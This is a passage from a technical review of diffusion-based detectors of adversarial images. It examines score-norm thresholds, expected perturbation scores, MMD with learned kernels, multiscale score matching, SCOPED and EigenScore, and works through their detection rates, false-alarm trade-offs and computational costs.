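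Two details make these numbers less certain. Of the timesteps they tried, Zhang and colleagues chose those that worked best against the Euclidean version of FGSM, one of the attacks in the evaluation, and S-N did worse at other noise levels. They also give the Euclidean budgets as 4/255, which, taken literally, is a change that rounding would remove. They probably scaled the budgets differently, so the Euclidean results are hard to compare with those of other work.

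### Matching the noise to the score norm

With a threshold, two images with nearly the same score norm can get very different treatment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the threshold with a gradual rule. They attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images with max-norm budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that the score norm rose steadily with the budget. The norm could therefore indicate how strong an attack is, and so how much noise is needed to remove it.

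Their better-performing rule sets the timestep up to which a cleaning method adds noise:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n(x) − μ)/τ)).

n(x) is the image's norm, μ is the average norm of 5,000 clean images, t* is the timestep that the method normally uses for every image, b is an optional increase, and τ sets how gradual the change is. With t* = 100, b = 0 and τ = 20, an image with an average norm gets timestep 50, an image 20 above the average gets 73, and an image 20 below it gets 27. The clean images came from the training data. If the score network had trained on them too, μ would be somewhat too low and new natural images would get more noise than intended.

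Sun and colleagues tested this rule and a linear one with three existing cleaning methods on CIFAR-10, using a max-norm budget of 8/255. When n(x) was the norm of a single score, in all six combinations clean accuracy rose, by 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points, and robust accuracy fell, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Several of these drops are within the variation between runs, but chance is a less convincing explanation because robust accuracy fell every time.

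Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of a single score to its sensitivity to the noise level, and their main version instead uses the norm of the average score over many noised copies. This version raised robust accuracy for all three methods by 0.4 to 4.2 points with the gradual rule, but robust accuracy still fell for all three with the linear rule. The choice of rule therefore mattered at least as much as the averaging, so using a single score can't fully explain the poor results.

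### From AUROC to alarms

An AUROC does not say how many attacks a detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. That requires the full distribution of score norms, which neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report in numbers. A rough estimate is possible if the norms of natural and attacked images both follow Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation. Let d be the distance between their means, in standard deviations. The difference between a random attacked image and a random natural one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

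AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

For the Euclidean version of FGSM on ImageNet, S-N had an AUROC of 0.883. If the scores of natural and attacked images are Gaussian with equal spread, their means are d = 1.19 × √2, or about 1.68, standard deviations apart, since Φ(1.19) = 0.883. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the natural mean and 0.64 above the attacked mean, so the detector would catch about 26% of the attacks. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 34% of natural images.

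If 100 of 100,000 images are attacks, the detector catches 26 of them and also flags 999 natural images, so only about 2.5% of the images it flags are attacks. The table gives the same calculation for other S-N results.

| Images and attack | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, Euclidean, 4/255 | 0.989 | 81% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet, FGSM, Euclidean, 4/255 | 0.883 | 26% | 2.5% |
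| ImageNet, BIM, 4/255 | 0.721 | 7% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.535 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Real score norms may not be Gaussian or equally spread, so the detection rates could be higher or lower than these. But at this false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms in the last column can't exceed about 9%. Even a detector that caught every attack would raise 999 false alarms for 100 real ones. Raising that limit requires a lower false-alarm rate. In the 0.883 example, lowering the rate to 0.1% would make about 7% of the alarms real, but the detector would catch only 8% of the attacks.

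How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged image. If a person has to inspect every one, 39 of every 40 inspections would be wasted in the 0.883 example. In the defence of Yoon and colleagues, a false alarm only means that the image gets more noise and a somewhat higher chance of a wrong label. Many more false alarms are therefore tolerable.

Another option is to test images in groups. Zhou and colleagues compare a window of recent images with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's internal features instead of the score. They then repeatedly pool the two sets, split the pool at random, and recompute the difference. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the difference that 99% of these splits stay below. With windows of only ten images, their test caught nearly every attack at 4/255. Grouping helps when attacks arrive together, and the windows they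 tested contained at least a fifth attacks. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, only about 1% of ten-image windows contain any, and those almost always contain just one.

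## Why one score per image is unreliable

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single score gives "highly fluctuating" results, and they propose averaging as the cure. Whether averaging can help depends on what fluctuates, and there are three candidates:

- The ranking of images by score norm may change with the noise level that the designer picks.
- At a fixed noise level, natural images may differ a lot from one another, because some photographs have much longer scores than others.
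- If the detector adds random noise to the image, two runs on the same image may give different score norms.

S-N adds no random noise, so random noise cannot explain its results. Its problems must come from the choice of noise level, differences between images, or the norm itself.

S-N's AUROC changed little as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of test images from 100 to 500, although they also write that S-N fluctuates with this number. It stayed between 0.983 and 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.883 and 0.892 on ImageNet. With 100 images of each kind, an AUROC of 0.88 has a sampling error of about 0.02, so chance alone could produce larger changes.

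### The choice of noise level

The norm shrinks for every image as the noise level rises. A new threshold can correct for that, but not for a change in how the images rank by norm. Zhang and colleagues tested S-N at many timesteps against the Euclidean version of FGSM, with a budget of 4/255. The noise levels in the table follow from the usual linear schedule, for pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Timestep | Noise level σ | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on ImageNet |
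|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.951 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.979 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.989 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.986 | 0.853 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.977 | 0.883 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.759 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.622 | 0.596 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.560 | – |

On CIFAR-10, any timestep from 1 to 20 works well, although σ grows more than sevenfold over that range. Performance collapses after timestep 20. On ImageNet, only timesteps 10 and 20 give an AUROC above 0.85, and timestep 1 is no better than guessing. Timestep 5, the best for CIFAR-10, gives only 0.717 on ImageNet. The complaint about sensitivity is therefore fair for ImageNet, but for CIFAR-10 it holds only at the higher noise levels. The sweep covers one attack at one budget, and the best timestep may differ for other attacks.

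Detection collapses at high noise levels because the denoiser smooths away real texture along with the attack. At timestep 100, σ is about ten times as large as a pixel change of 4/255, so the size of the denoiser's correction depends mostly on the picture. The poor results at timesteps 1 and 2 on ImageNet are harder to explain, since the same timesteps work on CIFAR-10. The two networks differ in design and training data, and at very low noise levels the score magnifies any errors a network makes.

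Sun and colleagues also point out that the best noise level may differ from image to image. If it depends on how strongly someone altered the image, the designer would need to know the strength of the alteration before choosing the noise level meant to detect it.

### Differences between natural images

Zhang and colleagues plotted the score norms of 200 randomly chosen natural and attacked ImageNet images at timesteps up to 50. The attack was FGSM with a budget of 1/255, and they added no noise to the images. Most natural images had smaller norms than attacked ones at the same timestep, but the two groups overlapped considerably at every timestep. This overlap doesn't show that the norm is very sensitive to the timestep, as they conclude, because overlap at a fixed timestep comes from differences between images and would exist even if the timestep had no effect.

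The overlap between the groups also depends heavily on the attack. Against FGSM at 1/255, S-N had an AUROC of 0.565 on ImageNet. If both groups of norms are Gaussian with equal spread, their means are 0.23 standard deviations apart and the two curves share 91% of their area. At 4/255 the AUROC was 0.983, which under the same assumption puts the means 3.0 standard deviations apart and reduces the shared area to 13%. The plot therefore shows one of the hardest cases that Zhang and colleagues tested.

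Image content probably accounts for much of the spread. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that generative models tend to give simpler images a higher probability. One of its experiments averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour. Only the complexity of the images changed, so that must have changed their probability.

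Diffusion models show a similar bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) explains that at low timesteps, where little noise is added, the noise is easier to predict on a simple image. The loss is therefore lower for simple images, even those unlike anything in the training data. The bias also appears within a single image. *LaRE$^2$* (2024), which uses the error of a single denoising step to detect AI-generated images, shows lower errors on smooth backgrounds than on detailed foregrounds.

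These results concern prediction errors rather than score norms, but the two are closely related for S-N. A raw image contains no added noise, so any noise the network predicts is an error. If errors grow with detail, a highly detailed photograph will have a large score norm even when it hasn't been attacked.

Two recent works measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file:

- *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) compared several out-of-distribution statistics on CIFAR-10 test images. All except its own new method depended strongly on file size.
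- *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) studied a statistic for telling whether an image was in a generative model's training set. Complex images got spuriously high values on three datasets, so it divides the statistic by a power of the file size.

The same correction might help the score norm, but dividing by file size could also remove part of the evidence of an attack, because attacks add fine patterns, which compress badly. The norm's relation to complexity may also differ between types of image. *AEROBLADE* (2024) passed images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and found that reconstruction errors rose clearly with complexity for real photographs but much less for generated ones. A correction fitted to natural images may therefore be wrong for attacked ones.

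### What the length leaves out

The score of a 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 entries, and S-N reduces them to a single length. This makes small attacks especially hard to see. Let a be the score of the natural image and b the change in the score that the attack causes. Then

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + 2a·b + ‖b‖².

In a space with so many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the middle term is usually small. If b is also much shorter than a, the length grows by only about ‖b‖²/(2‖a‖). For example, with ‖a‖ = 100 and ‖b‖ = 10, the score changes by a tenth of its length, but its length rises only from 100 to 100.5.

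If this is what happens, the effect of an attack on the norm should grow with the square of the budget, so four times the budget should shift the norms about 16 times as far. The ImageNet results fit this fairly well. If we convert the AUROCs of all 12 attacks into distances between Gaussian means, as above, the distances at 4/255 are about 9 to 16 times those at 1/255. The distances at 1/255 are rough because they come from AUROCs close to 0.5, but all 12 ratios are far above the factor of four that a proportional effect would give.

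A detector that compares whole score vectors should therefore do much better on weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested such a detector, EPS-AD, in a version that adds no noise to the images. At 1/255 on ImageNet, its AUROC ranged from 0.926 to 0.996, compared with 0.520 to 0.565 for S-N. Not all of this gain comes from using the direction, because EPS-AD also combines several timesteps and uses a measure of similarity trained on attacked images. But both detectors used images without added noise, and EPS-AD's high AUROC shows that those images contained ample evidence of the attacks. Adding noise raised the AUROC of EPS-AD by another 1.9 percentage points on average.

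### Short scores at improbable points

A score can also be short at a point that is very improbable. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the identity

‖∇ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇p(x)‖ / p(x).

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density itself. A low density therefore tends to make the score long, but an improbable point can still have a short score if the density is flat there, as it is at the top of a small, isolated peak.

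Suppose 99.9% of the data lie around −5 and 0.1% around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The density at +5 is a thousandth of the density at −5, but the score is practically zero at both, because each is the top of a peak. Adding noise with σ = 5 widens both peaks until the large one dominates at +5, where the score becomes −0.38. Its magnitude is about twice what is typical for data with this much noise, so the point now looks unusual.

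Mahmood and colleagues give a similar example, in which most of the data lie around 10, with a sparse region around 30 and a small separate peak around 50. Noise with σ = 0.1 was enough to produce large score norms in the sparse region. At the small peak, the norm was still small with σ = 10 and became large only with σ = 20, but by then the norms in the sparse region were about the same as those of normal data. No single noise level worked for every kind of outlier, so they combine the norms from several levels.

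They found the same problem in real images. They trained a score network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured the norms of its scores at the lowest noise level. The norms were large for CIFAR-10 photographs, as they should be, but about the same for handwritten digits as for clothing, so a threshold on the norm could not separate digits from clothing.

One score per image is unreliable because the score near a peak barely depends on how much of the data the peak contains. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Mingtian Zhang, 2022) calls this "blindness" and shows it with two mixtures that have the same two peaks. One peak holds 20% of the data in the first mixture and 80% in the second, yet the mixtures' scores are nearly identical wherever either mixture has much data.

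Between two equal peaks, the score is zero only at the exact midpoint. Liu and colleagues include points between clusters among the cases where the score has a large norm, because the nearby clusters pull strongly. With clusters around −5 and +5, again with a standard deviation of 1, the norm rises from zero at the midpoint to 2.2 at a distance of 0.1 and 4.4 at a distance of 0.5. A tiny shift can therefore make a natural-looking point look suspicious.

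It is unclear how often this lets adversarial examples escape detection. Mahmood and colleagues studied images of a different kind from the training data, which can lie far from all of it. An attacked photograph stays close to its original, and nothing in an ordinary attack steers it toward a flat spot. An attacker who deliberately reduces the score's length is more likely to find one. Adding more noise would not easily solve this, because S-N can barely detect attacks by timestep 100.

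### Does one image hold too little information?

Zhang and colleagues say, more generally, that single scores fail because one sample provides "insufficient information". They describe the noised copies as multiple views of the image.

These views are not like photographs of an object from several sides. The detector makes each copy from the same image and some random numbers, and the random numbers have nothing to do with whether anyone attacked the image. Anything that a detector could learn from the copies, it could also learn from the image, because it can always make the copies itself. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If A records whether the image x is an attack, and y₁ to yₖ are the noised copies, then

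I(A; y₁, …, yₖ) ≤ I(A; x),

where I measures how much the second quantity reveals about the first.

A single pixel shows what more copies can achieve. Suppose its natural value is 0.50 and the attack changes it to 0.53. Anyone who knows the natural value can see the attack in the raw pixel. Noise of σ = 0.08 nearly hides this difference of 0.03 in a single copy. Averaging 100 copies reduces the error to 0.008, so the difference is visible again. With unlimited copies, the average returns to the raw pixel value, because averaging removes only the noise that the detector added.

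So the claim holds for the score norm but not for the image. The score norm is one number computed from one pass through the network, and it can easily fail to reflect evidence that the image contains. More passes can help because they draw on more of what the network has learned about natural images, and because the copies, unlike the raw image, resemble the network's training data.

Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) make this distinction precise for mixtures of two peaks in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. As noise is added, the data contain less information about each peak's share. But the score can become more informative about the shares, because the peaks start to overlap and their relative sizes begin to affect the slope. They prove that, under certain conditions, an estimate based on an imprecise score at a suitable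 intermediate noise level has a smaller worst-case error than any estimate based on an equally imprecise version of the noise-free score. Their result concerns estimating shares rather than detecting attacks, but it shows how scores at several noise levels can provide more information about the distribution of natural images, even though adding noise can't add information about the image under test.

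Zhang and colleagues conclude more modestly in their conference slides that one score is "useful but not effective enough". They also argue, from a calculation with Gaussian data, that no single timestep gives both a large gap between the groups and a small spread.

### Measuring what averaging could remove

A designer can test in advance whether averaging is likely to help. This requires natural images that the network was not trained on and attacked images that will not be used in the final evaluation.

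1. Compute the score norms at several timesteps and the AUROC at each. This shows how much the choice of noise level matters.
2. At each timestep, add fresh noise to every image several times and compute the norm each time.
3. Split the variance of the natural images' norms into a part within images and a part between images.

For the split, let W be the variance of the norm across repeated draws for one image, averaged over all images. If there are k draws per image, the variance of the image averages contains a leftover W/k from the random noise. Subtracting it gives the variance between images:

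B = (variance of the image averages) − W/k.

A detector that averages m draws has a variance of B + W/m for natural images. More draws shrink W/m but don't change B.

In two invented detectors, attacks raise the average norm by 5 and the total variance is 10. If we again assume Gaussian norms with equal spread, both detectors have the same AUROC with one draw.

| Between images (B) | Within images (W) | AUROC, one draw | AUROC, average of 20 draws |
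|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.998 |

S-N adds no noise, so its W is 0 and repeating it would change nothing. W may also be small for a version that adds noise. On CIFAR-10 at timestep 5, the length of the added noise varies by only about 1.3% between draws, and the norm would vary by about as much if the network recovered that noise almost perfectly.

Averaging the score's norm over noise levels brings natural images closer together if different images stand out at different timesteps. But a highly detailed photograph with one of the largest norms at every timestep will also have a large average, so it will remain a false alarm. Comparing how natural images rank at each timestep shows whether the same ones stand out each time. Rescaling the norms before averaging, so that natural images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every timestep, keeps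 the lowest noise levels from dominating.

The order of operations matters too. EPS averages the score vectors and takes the length afterwards, which is not the same as averaging the lengths. If an image's scores have the mean vector m and a total variance V, summed over all entries, the average of k independent scores has an expected squared length of

‖m‖² + V/k.

V can be large even if the lengths hardly vary between draws, because each draw points in a different direction. Averaging the vectors can then remove a large random component that averaging their lengths would keep. The designer should also estimate ‖m‖² and V for each image, and check whether ‖m‖² separates attacked images from natural ones better than a single norm does.

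With 500 natural and 500 attacked images, seven timesteps and ten draws at each, the test requires 70,000 passes through the network. This would take just under an hour on one graphics card, based on the running times Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet.

Before averaging an image's scores, it is also worth checking whether they vary more between draws for attacked images than for natural ones. Zhou and colleagues expect attacked images to respond less stably to small random noise because they tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundaries, and they base one of their two test statistics on that difference. They measure it in the classifier's internal features, so it may not carry over to scores. If it does, the variation between draws is evidence of an attack, and a detector that keeps only the average discards it.

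## Averaging the score over many noised copies

A detector can use several noise levels if no single one is enough to detect every suspicious image. Mahmood and colleagues compute the norm of the score at each noise level and examine the pattern of norms. Zhang and colleagues instead average the score vectors. This combines the noise levels into one vector but keeps information about direction, which a norm discards.

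### One norm per noise level

The method of Mahmood and colleagues, multiscale score matching analysis, needs only natural images:

1. Train a score network on ten noise levels, from σ = 1 down to 0.01.
2. For each training image, compute the score norm at every level and multiply it by σ, so that the ten numbers have similar sizes.
3. Fit a second, much simpler model to these lists of ten numbers.
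4. Flag a new image if its list is unusual under that model.

For the second model they tried a mixture of Gaussians, a normalizing flow (a neural network that computes exact densities), and the distance to the nearest lists from the training images.

In the toy mixture, the sparse outliers near 30 have unusually large score norms only at the two lower noise levels, while points in the false mode near 50 have them only at the highest. A threshold at any one level misses one of the two groups, but using the norms from all levels together detects both, because neither pattern occurs among the normal data.

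As written, the method gives the network the image without added noise and changes only the noise level passed to the network. This works because the noise level affects more than the scale of the network's output. In Song and Ermon's later design, the noise level only rescales one vector, so the list of norms would hold no more information than a single norm.

The second model also learns from the score network's training images, whose scores can have unusually small norms, so held-out natural images would be a better choice.

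Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on out-of-distribution images, not on attacks. It separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.991 using nearest neighbours and 0.955 using the Gaussian mixture. The gradient norm of Grathwohl and colleagues' classifier reached 0.83. Three noise levels were too few, and more than ten brought no clear gain. On brain scans, with children aged 9 to 11 as the normal group, the AUROC was 0.999 for one-year-olds and 0.950 for six-year-olds, whose brains look more like the normal group's.

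Performance drops much further when the two sets of images are alike. Barkley and colleagues report that the method has an AUROC of 0.957 when separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, but only 0.615 when separating it from CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other objects. An attacked photograph is even closer in content to its original, so the high figures are weak evidence that the method can detect attacks. The fine pattern that an attack adds might still show up at the lowest noise levels.

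A norm over the whole image also cannot show where the unusual part is. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2024) therefore computes the norms separately for small patches of a brain scan. A normalizing flow then estimates how likely each patch's norms are, given the patch's position and the appearance of the whole scan. On scans with simulated lesions, the method found 83% of the lesions, and 96% of the regions it marked were lesions. This could help detect attacks that alter one region of an image, but most of the attacks described here change pixels everywhere.

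### The expected perturbation score

Zhang and colleagues define the expected perturbation score (EPS) of an image x as

S(x) = E[∇ log pₜ(x)], with t drawn evenly from 0 to T.

Here pₜ is the density of natural images after the noise of timestep t, and T is the highest timestep the detector uses. The formula takes the score at x itself. The procedure first adds noise to x, which brings it closer to the network's training data:

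1. For each timestep t from 1 to T, draw fresh Gaussian noise z and form the copy xₜ = γₜx + σₜz.
2. Run the score network on each copy, giving it the matching timestep.
3. Average the T output vectors, entry by entry.

The averaged score has as many entries as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The procedure makes only one noised copy per timestep, so averaging over noise levels also averages over random draws of the noise.

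Averaging helps because an attack shifts every noised copy in the same direction, while the added noise differs from copy to copy. Suppose the attack changes a pixel value by δ and the denoiser removes this change along with the noise. At timestep t, the pixel's score contains an attack part, −δ/σₜ², and a noise part, −z/σₜ. The table compares their sizes for δ = 4/255, using the usual linear schedule.

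| Timesteps used | Attack part divided by typical noise part |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 3.0 |
| 5 only | 1.1 |
| 20 only | 0.4 |
| Average of 1 to 20 | 5.0 |

Real denoisers remove only part of an attack, so the true ratios are lower, especially at timesteps where the network estimates the score poorly. The denoiser also removes some natural texture, which adds up across copies as the attack does, so the differences between natural images remain after averaging.

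Score vectors are longer at low noise levels, so the average gives those levels more weight. With T = 20, the first five timesteps account for about half of the total length of the vectors in the sum. Reproducing the method with a network that predicts noise requires dividing its output by σₜ before averaging.

Zhang and colleagues use T = 20 for CIFAR-10 and T = 50 for ImageNet. As with S-N, they chose these values using an attack that is also in the evaluation, in this case a sweep against the Euclidean version of FGSM, where these values did best. They support the definition with a theorem about Gaussian data.

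### Using only the length of the average

The simpler of the two detectors, EPS-N, computes the Euclidean length ‖S(x)‖ and flags the image if this length exceeds a threshold. As with S-N, the designer can set the threshold from natural images alone, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

EPS-N is the norm of the average score vector, which can be smaller than the average of the copies' norms. For example, if two copies have scores (3, 4) and (3, −4), both norms are 5, so the average norm is 5. But the second entries cancel when the vectors are averaged, giving (3, 0), which has norm 3. EPS-N therefore depends on how closely the scores align in direction as well as how large they are.

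Like S-N, EPS-N ignores the direction of the final vector. Zhang and colleagues think this explains its weak results against Euclidean attacks on ImageNet. Their main detector, EPS-AD, compares the whole vectors.

### Comparing the average with those of natural images

EPS-AD asks how similar the EPS of the test image is to the EPS of natural images. It measures similarity with a kernel, a function k(a, b) that takes two vectors and returns a number. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

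k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2h²)),

which is 1 when the vectors are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width h sets how quickly it falls.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns a kernel into a distance between two distributions. If X and X′ are independent draws from the first and Y and Y′ from the second, its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

The first two terms measure how similar draws are within each distribution, and the last term measures how similar they are between the two. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

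In EPS-AD, one of the two sets is a reference set of n natural images x₁ to xₙ, and the other contains just the test image y. Zhang and colleagues estimate the squared distance as

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y)).

For a small example, let each EPS be a single number, let the reference set contain 0 and 1, and set h = 1. The first term is 0.80 and the last is 1. A test image with an EPS of 0.5 has an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference set, so the squared distance is 0.80 − 1.76 + 1 = 0.04. With an EPS of 3, the average similarity is 0.07, so the squared distance is 1.66.

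The first term is the same for every test image, and the last is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, so the ranking of test images depends only on their average similarity to the reference set. In effect, EPS-AD estimates the density of natural images around S(y) and flags test images where that density is low. This resembles the PixelCNN detector of Song and colleagues, except that the density is over averaged scores instead of pixels.

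Researchers more often use the MMD to compare two groups, which need to be sizeable. Zhou and colleagues tested an MMD-based detector on a classifier's internal features, with PGD attacks at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and a 5% false-alarm rate. It detected 83% of windows containing 50 attacked images, but only 29% of windows containing ten. They attribute this to the MMD mainly measuring shifts in the average, which makes it insensitive to changes in spread. A single image has no spread to measure, so EPS-AD can work only if the attack moves that image's EPS well away from those of natural images.

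Testing one image at a time also loses the false-alarm guarantee that a group test gets from shuffling images between the groups. The designer can recover much of it by setting the threshold on natural images, as for S-N. Those images must not be in the reference set, because an image's similarity to itself is always 1, which would make it look more natural than it is.

### Learning the kernel

A Gaussian kernel adds up squared differences over all entries with equal weight, so entries that vary a lot among natural images can swamp those that change under attack. It also behaves the same everywhere, whatever the local shape of the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this second problem in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* with two distributions that have nine clusters each, in the same places. The clusters are all round in one distribution and have different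 shapes and tilts in the other. No single kernel width suits all nine clusters, so a test with a Gaussian kernel needs many samples to tell the distributions apart.

Their remedy is a deep kernel, which first passes the inputs through a neural network φ:

k(a, b) = [(1 − ε₀) κ(φ(a), φ(b)) + ε₀] · q(a, b).

κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor q keeps the similarity low for inputs that are far apart, even if φ maps them to the same place. The ε₀ term ensures that the MMD is zero only for identical distributions, however badly training goes. The similarity of an input to itself is still 1, so the ranking in EPS-AD still depends only on the average similarity to the reference set.

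Making the MMD between two training groups as large as possible would be a poor goal, because multiplying the kernel by a constant raises the MMD without improving the test. Liu and colleagues instead maximise

J = MMD² / (standard deviation of its estimate),

where the standard deviation is the one that applies when the groups differ. In large samples, the kernel with the highest J gives approximately the highest detection rate. Each training step draws a batch from each group, computes J, and adjusts φ, ε₀ and the two kernel widths to increase it. The final test uses data that played no part in training.

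In one experiment, the test compared 400 real handwritten digits with 400 computer-generated ones at a 5% false-alarm rate. It detected the difference 99.6% of the time with a deep kernel and 36% of the time with a Gaussian kernel of optimised width.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same training to EPS vectors. One group contains the EPS of 10,000 natural images, and the other contains those of 10,000 FGSM examples and 10,000 Euclidean FGSM examples, all with a budget of 1/255. For φ they adapt a network designed to tell real images from generated ones. The instructions published with their code use 300 output features, 200 passes through the training data and a reference set of 500 natural images. The instructions also set a learning rate of 0.002 for both datasets, but the paper gives 0.00002 for CIFAR-10, so a reproduction may need to try both.

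Unlike S-N and EPS-N, EPS-AD learns from attacks. It uses one trained kernel per dataset against all attacks and budgets, which is a much harder test than training a new detector for each attack. But the evaluation includes the two FGSM variants used in training, and most of the other attacks also follow the classifier's loss gradient. An attack that affects the score very differently could be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the kernel on a general public dataset but leave this to future work.

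The training also makes it harder to say why EPS-AD works. A common way to compare two groups is to train a classifier to tell them apart and measure its accuracy. Liu and colleagues show that this is almost a special case of the MMD with a particular kernel, so EPS-AD is closely related to a classifier trained on natural and attacked EPS vectors. Zhang and colleagues do not compare EPS-AD with such a classifier, so it is unclear how much the MMD itself contributes. In the digit experiment, the deep kernel clearly outperformed two classifier-based tests, which succeeded 65% and 71% of the time, but that experiment compared groups of 400 images rather than single images.

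### What the procedure costs

Nearly all the computation goes into the T passes through the score network. The table gives the times Zhang and colleagues measured for EPS-AD on one graphics card, with the number of images the card could check per day at that speed.

| Images | T | Seconds per image | Images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.043 | 2.0 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.090 | 960,000 |
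| ImageNet, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels | 50 | 0.780 | 111,000 |
| ImageNet, full input size | 20 | 0.992 | 87,000 |
| ImageNet, full input size | 50 | 2.369 | 36,000 |

On CIFAR-10 this is slightly slower than three older detectors, which take 0.012 to 0.029 seconds. On ImageNet the older detectors take 0.020 to 0.069 seconds, and EPS-AD with T = 50 takes 34 to 118 times as long. That delay may be acceptable for checking uploaded photographs, but not for a car's camera that produces many frames a second.

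Preparing the detector takes longer. At the same speeds, computing the EPS of the kernel's 30,000 training images takes about 22 minutes for CIFAR-10 and almost 20 hours for ImageNet, not counting the time to create the attacks. The reference set adds little computation because the detector can compute its 500 vectors once and store them. For 256-by-256 colour images, these vectors take up about 390 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

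Shrinking ImageNet images to 128 by 128 pixels cut the time per image by two thirds, and the method still detected the one attack tested almost as well. Zhang and colleagues also propose using only every second timestep, which would halve the number of passes. Because no copy depends on the result for another, a system with enough hardware could process them all at once. Generating an image with a diffusion model doesn't allow this, since each step starts from the output of the step before.

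### Adding curvature to the score

The other way to get more from a score network is to measure how the score changes around the image. SCOPED, the method of Barkley and colleagues, divides the squared score norm by the curvature of the log density:

R(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x), where κ(x) = −Σᵢ ∂²log p(x)/∂xᵢ².

The two quantities have the same average over samples from p, so R should be near 1 for typical samples. For a Gaussian with d dimensions, mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the curvature is d/σ² everywhere and R(x) = ‖x‖²/(dσ²). With 3,072 dimensions, R typically differs from 1 by less than 0.03 for samples from this Gaussian. At the mean, R is 0. SCOPED flags this value as it would one far above 1, but a threshold on the score norm would not flag the mean.

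Computing the curvature exactly would take about one extra pass per pixel value. Barkley and colleagues estimate it from a random vector v. They compute how the score changes when the input moves slightly along v, multiply this change by v entry by entry, and add up the products. On average, the sum equals the curvature, up to a sign. This takes about as much computation as one more pass, so checking an image at two timesteps takes the equivalent of four passes, compared with ten for multiscale score matching.

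SCOPED was tested on out-of-distribution images and on data from simulated robots. On nine pairs of image datasets, its average AUROC was 0.892, below the 0.928 of multiscale score matching. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it was 0.477, no better than guessing. Choosing the best timestep for that pair in hindsight raised this to 0.768, so using curvature does not remove the dependence on the noise level.

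### Adding the uncertainty of the denoiser

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image y, and their covariance describes how much they vary and in which directions. It follows from the denoiser D:

Cov[x | y] = σ² ∇D(y),

where ∇D(y) describes how each denoised pixel value responds to changes in each input value.

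With two equal clusters around −3 and +3, the score at 0 is zero, so its norm doesn't flag the point. EigenScore would flag it, because the clean value given a noisy input of 0 is equally likely to be near −3 or +3, so its variance is about 9. But for Gaussian data, the covariance of the clean value is the same for every noisy input. With a data variance of 1 and σ = 0.5, the denoiser returns 0.8y for a noisy input y, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 whether y is 0 or 100. EigenScore therefore depends entirely on the data not being Gaussian, and it could miss inputs that a score norm would easily catch.

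EigenScore uses only the largest eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances along the directions of greatest uncertainty. To find them, it moves the noisy image slightly back and forth along a few directions, measures how the denoised image changes, and repeats this with improved directions. It then averages the eigenvalues over several noise draws, rescales them at each timestep using the training images, and adds them up.

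Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 across twelve pairs of image datasets, compared with 0.817 for the next best method. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their method reached 0.884, while other diffusion-based methods stayed below 0.62. Increasing the number of noise draws from 5 to 20 raised the average AUROC only from 0.832 to 0.834, and increasing the number of timesteps from 5 to 10 lowered it from 0.834 to 0.808. Extra copies help little once the random error is small, and extra noise levels can make detection worse if they are less informative.

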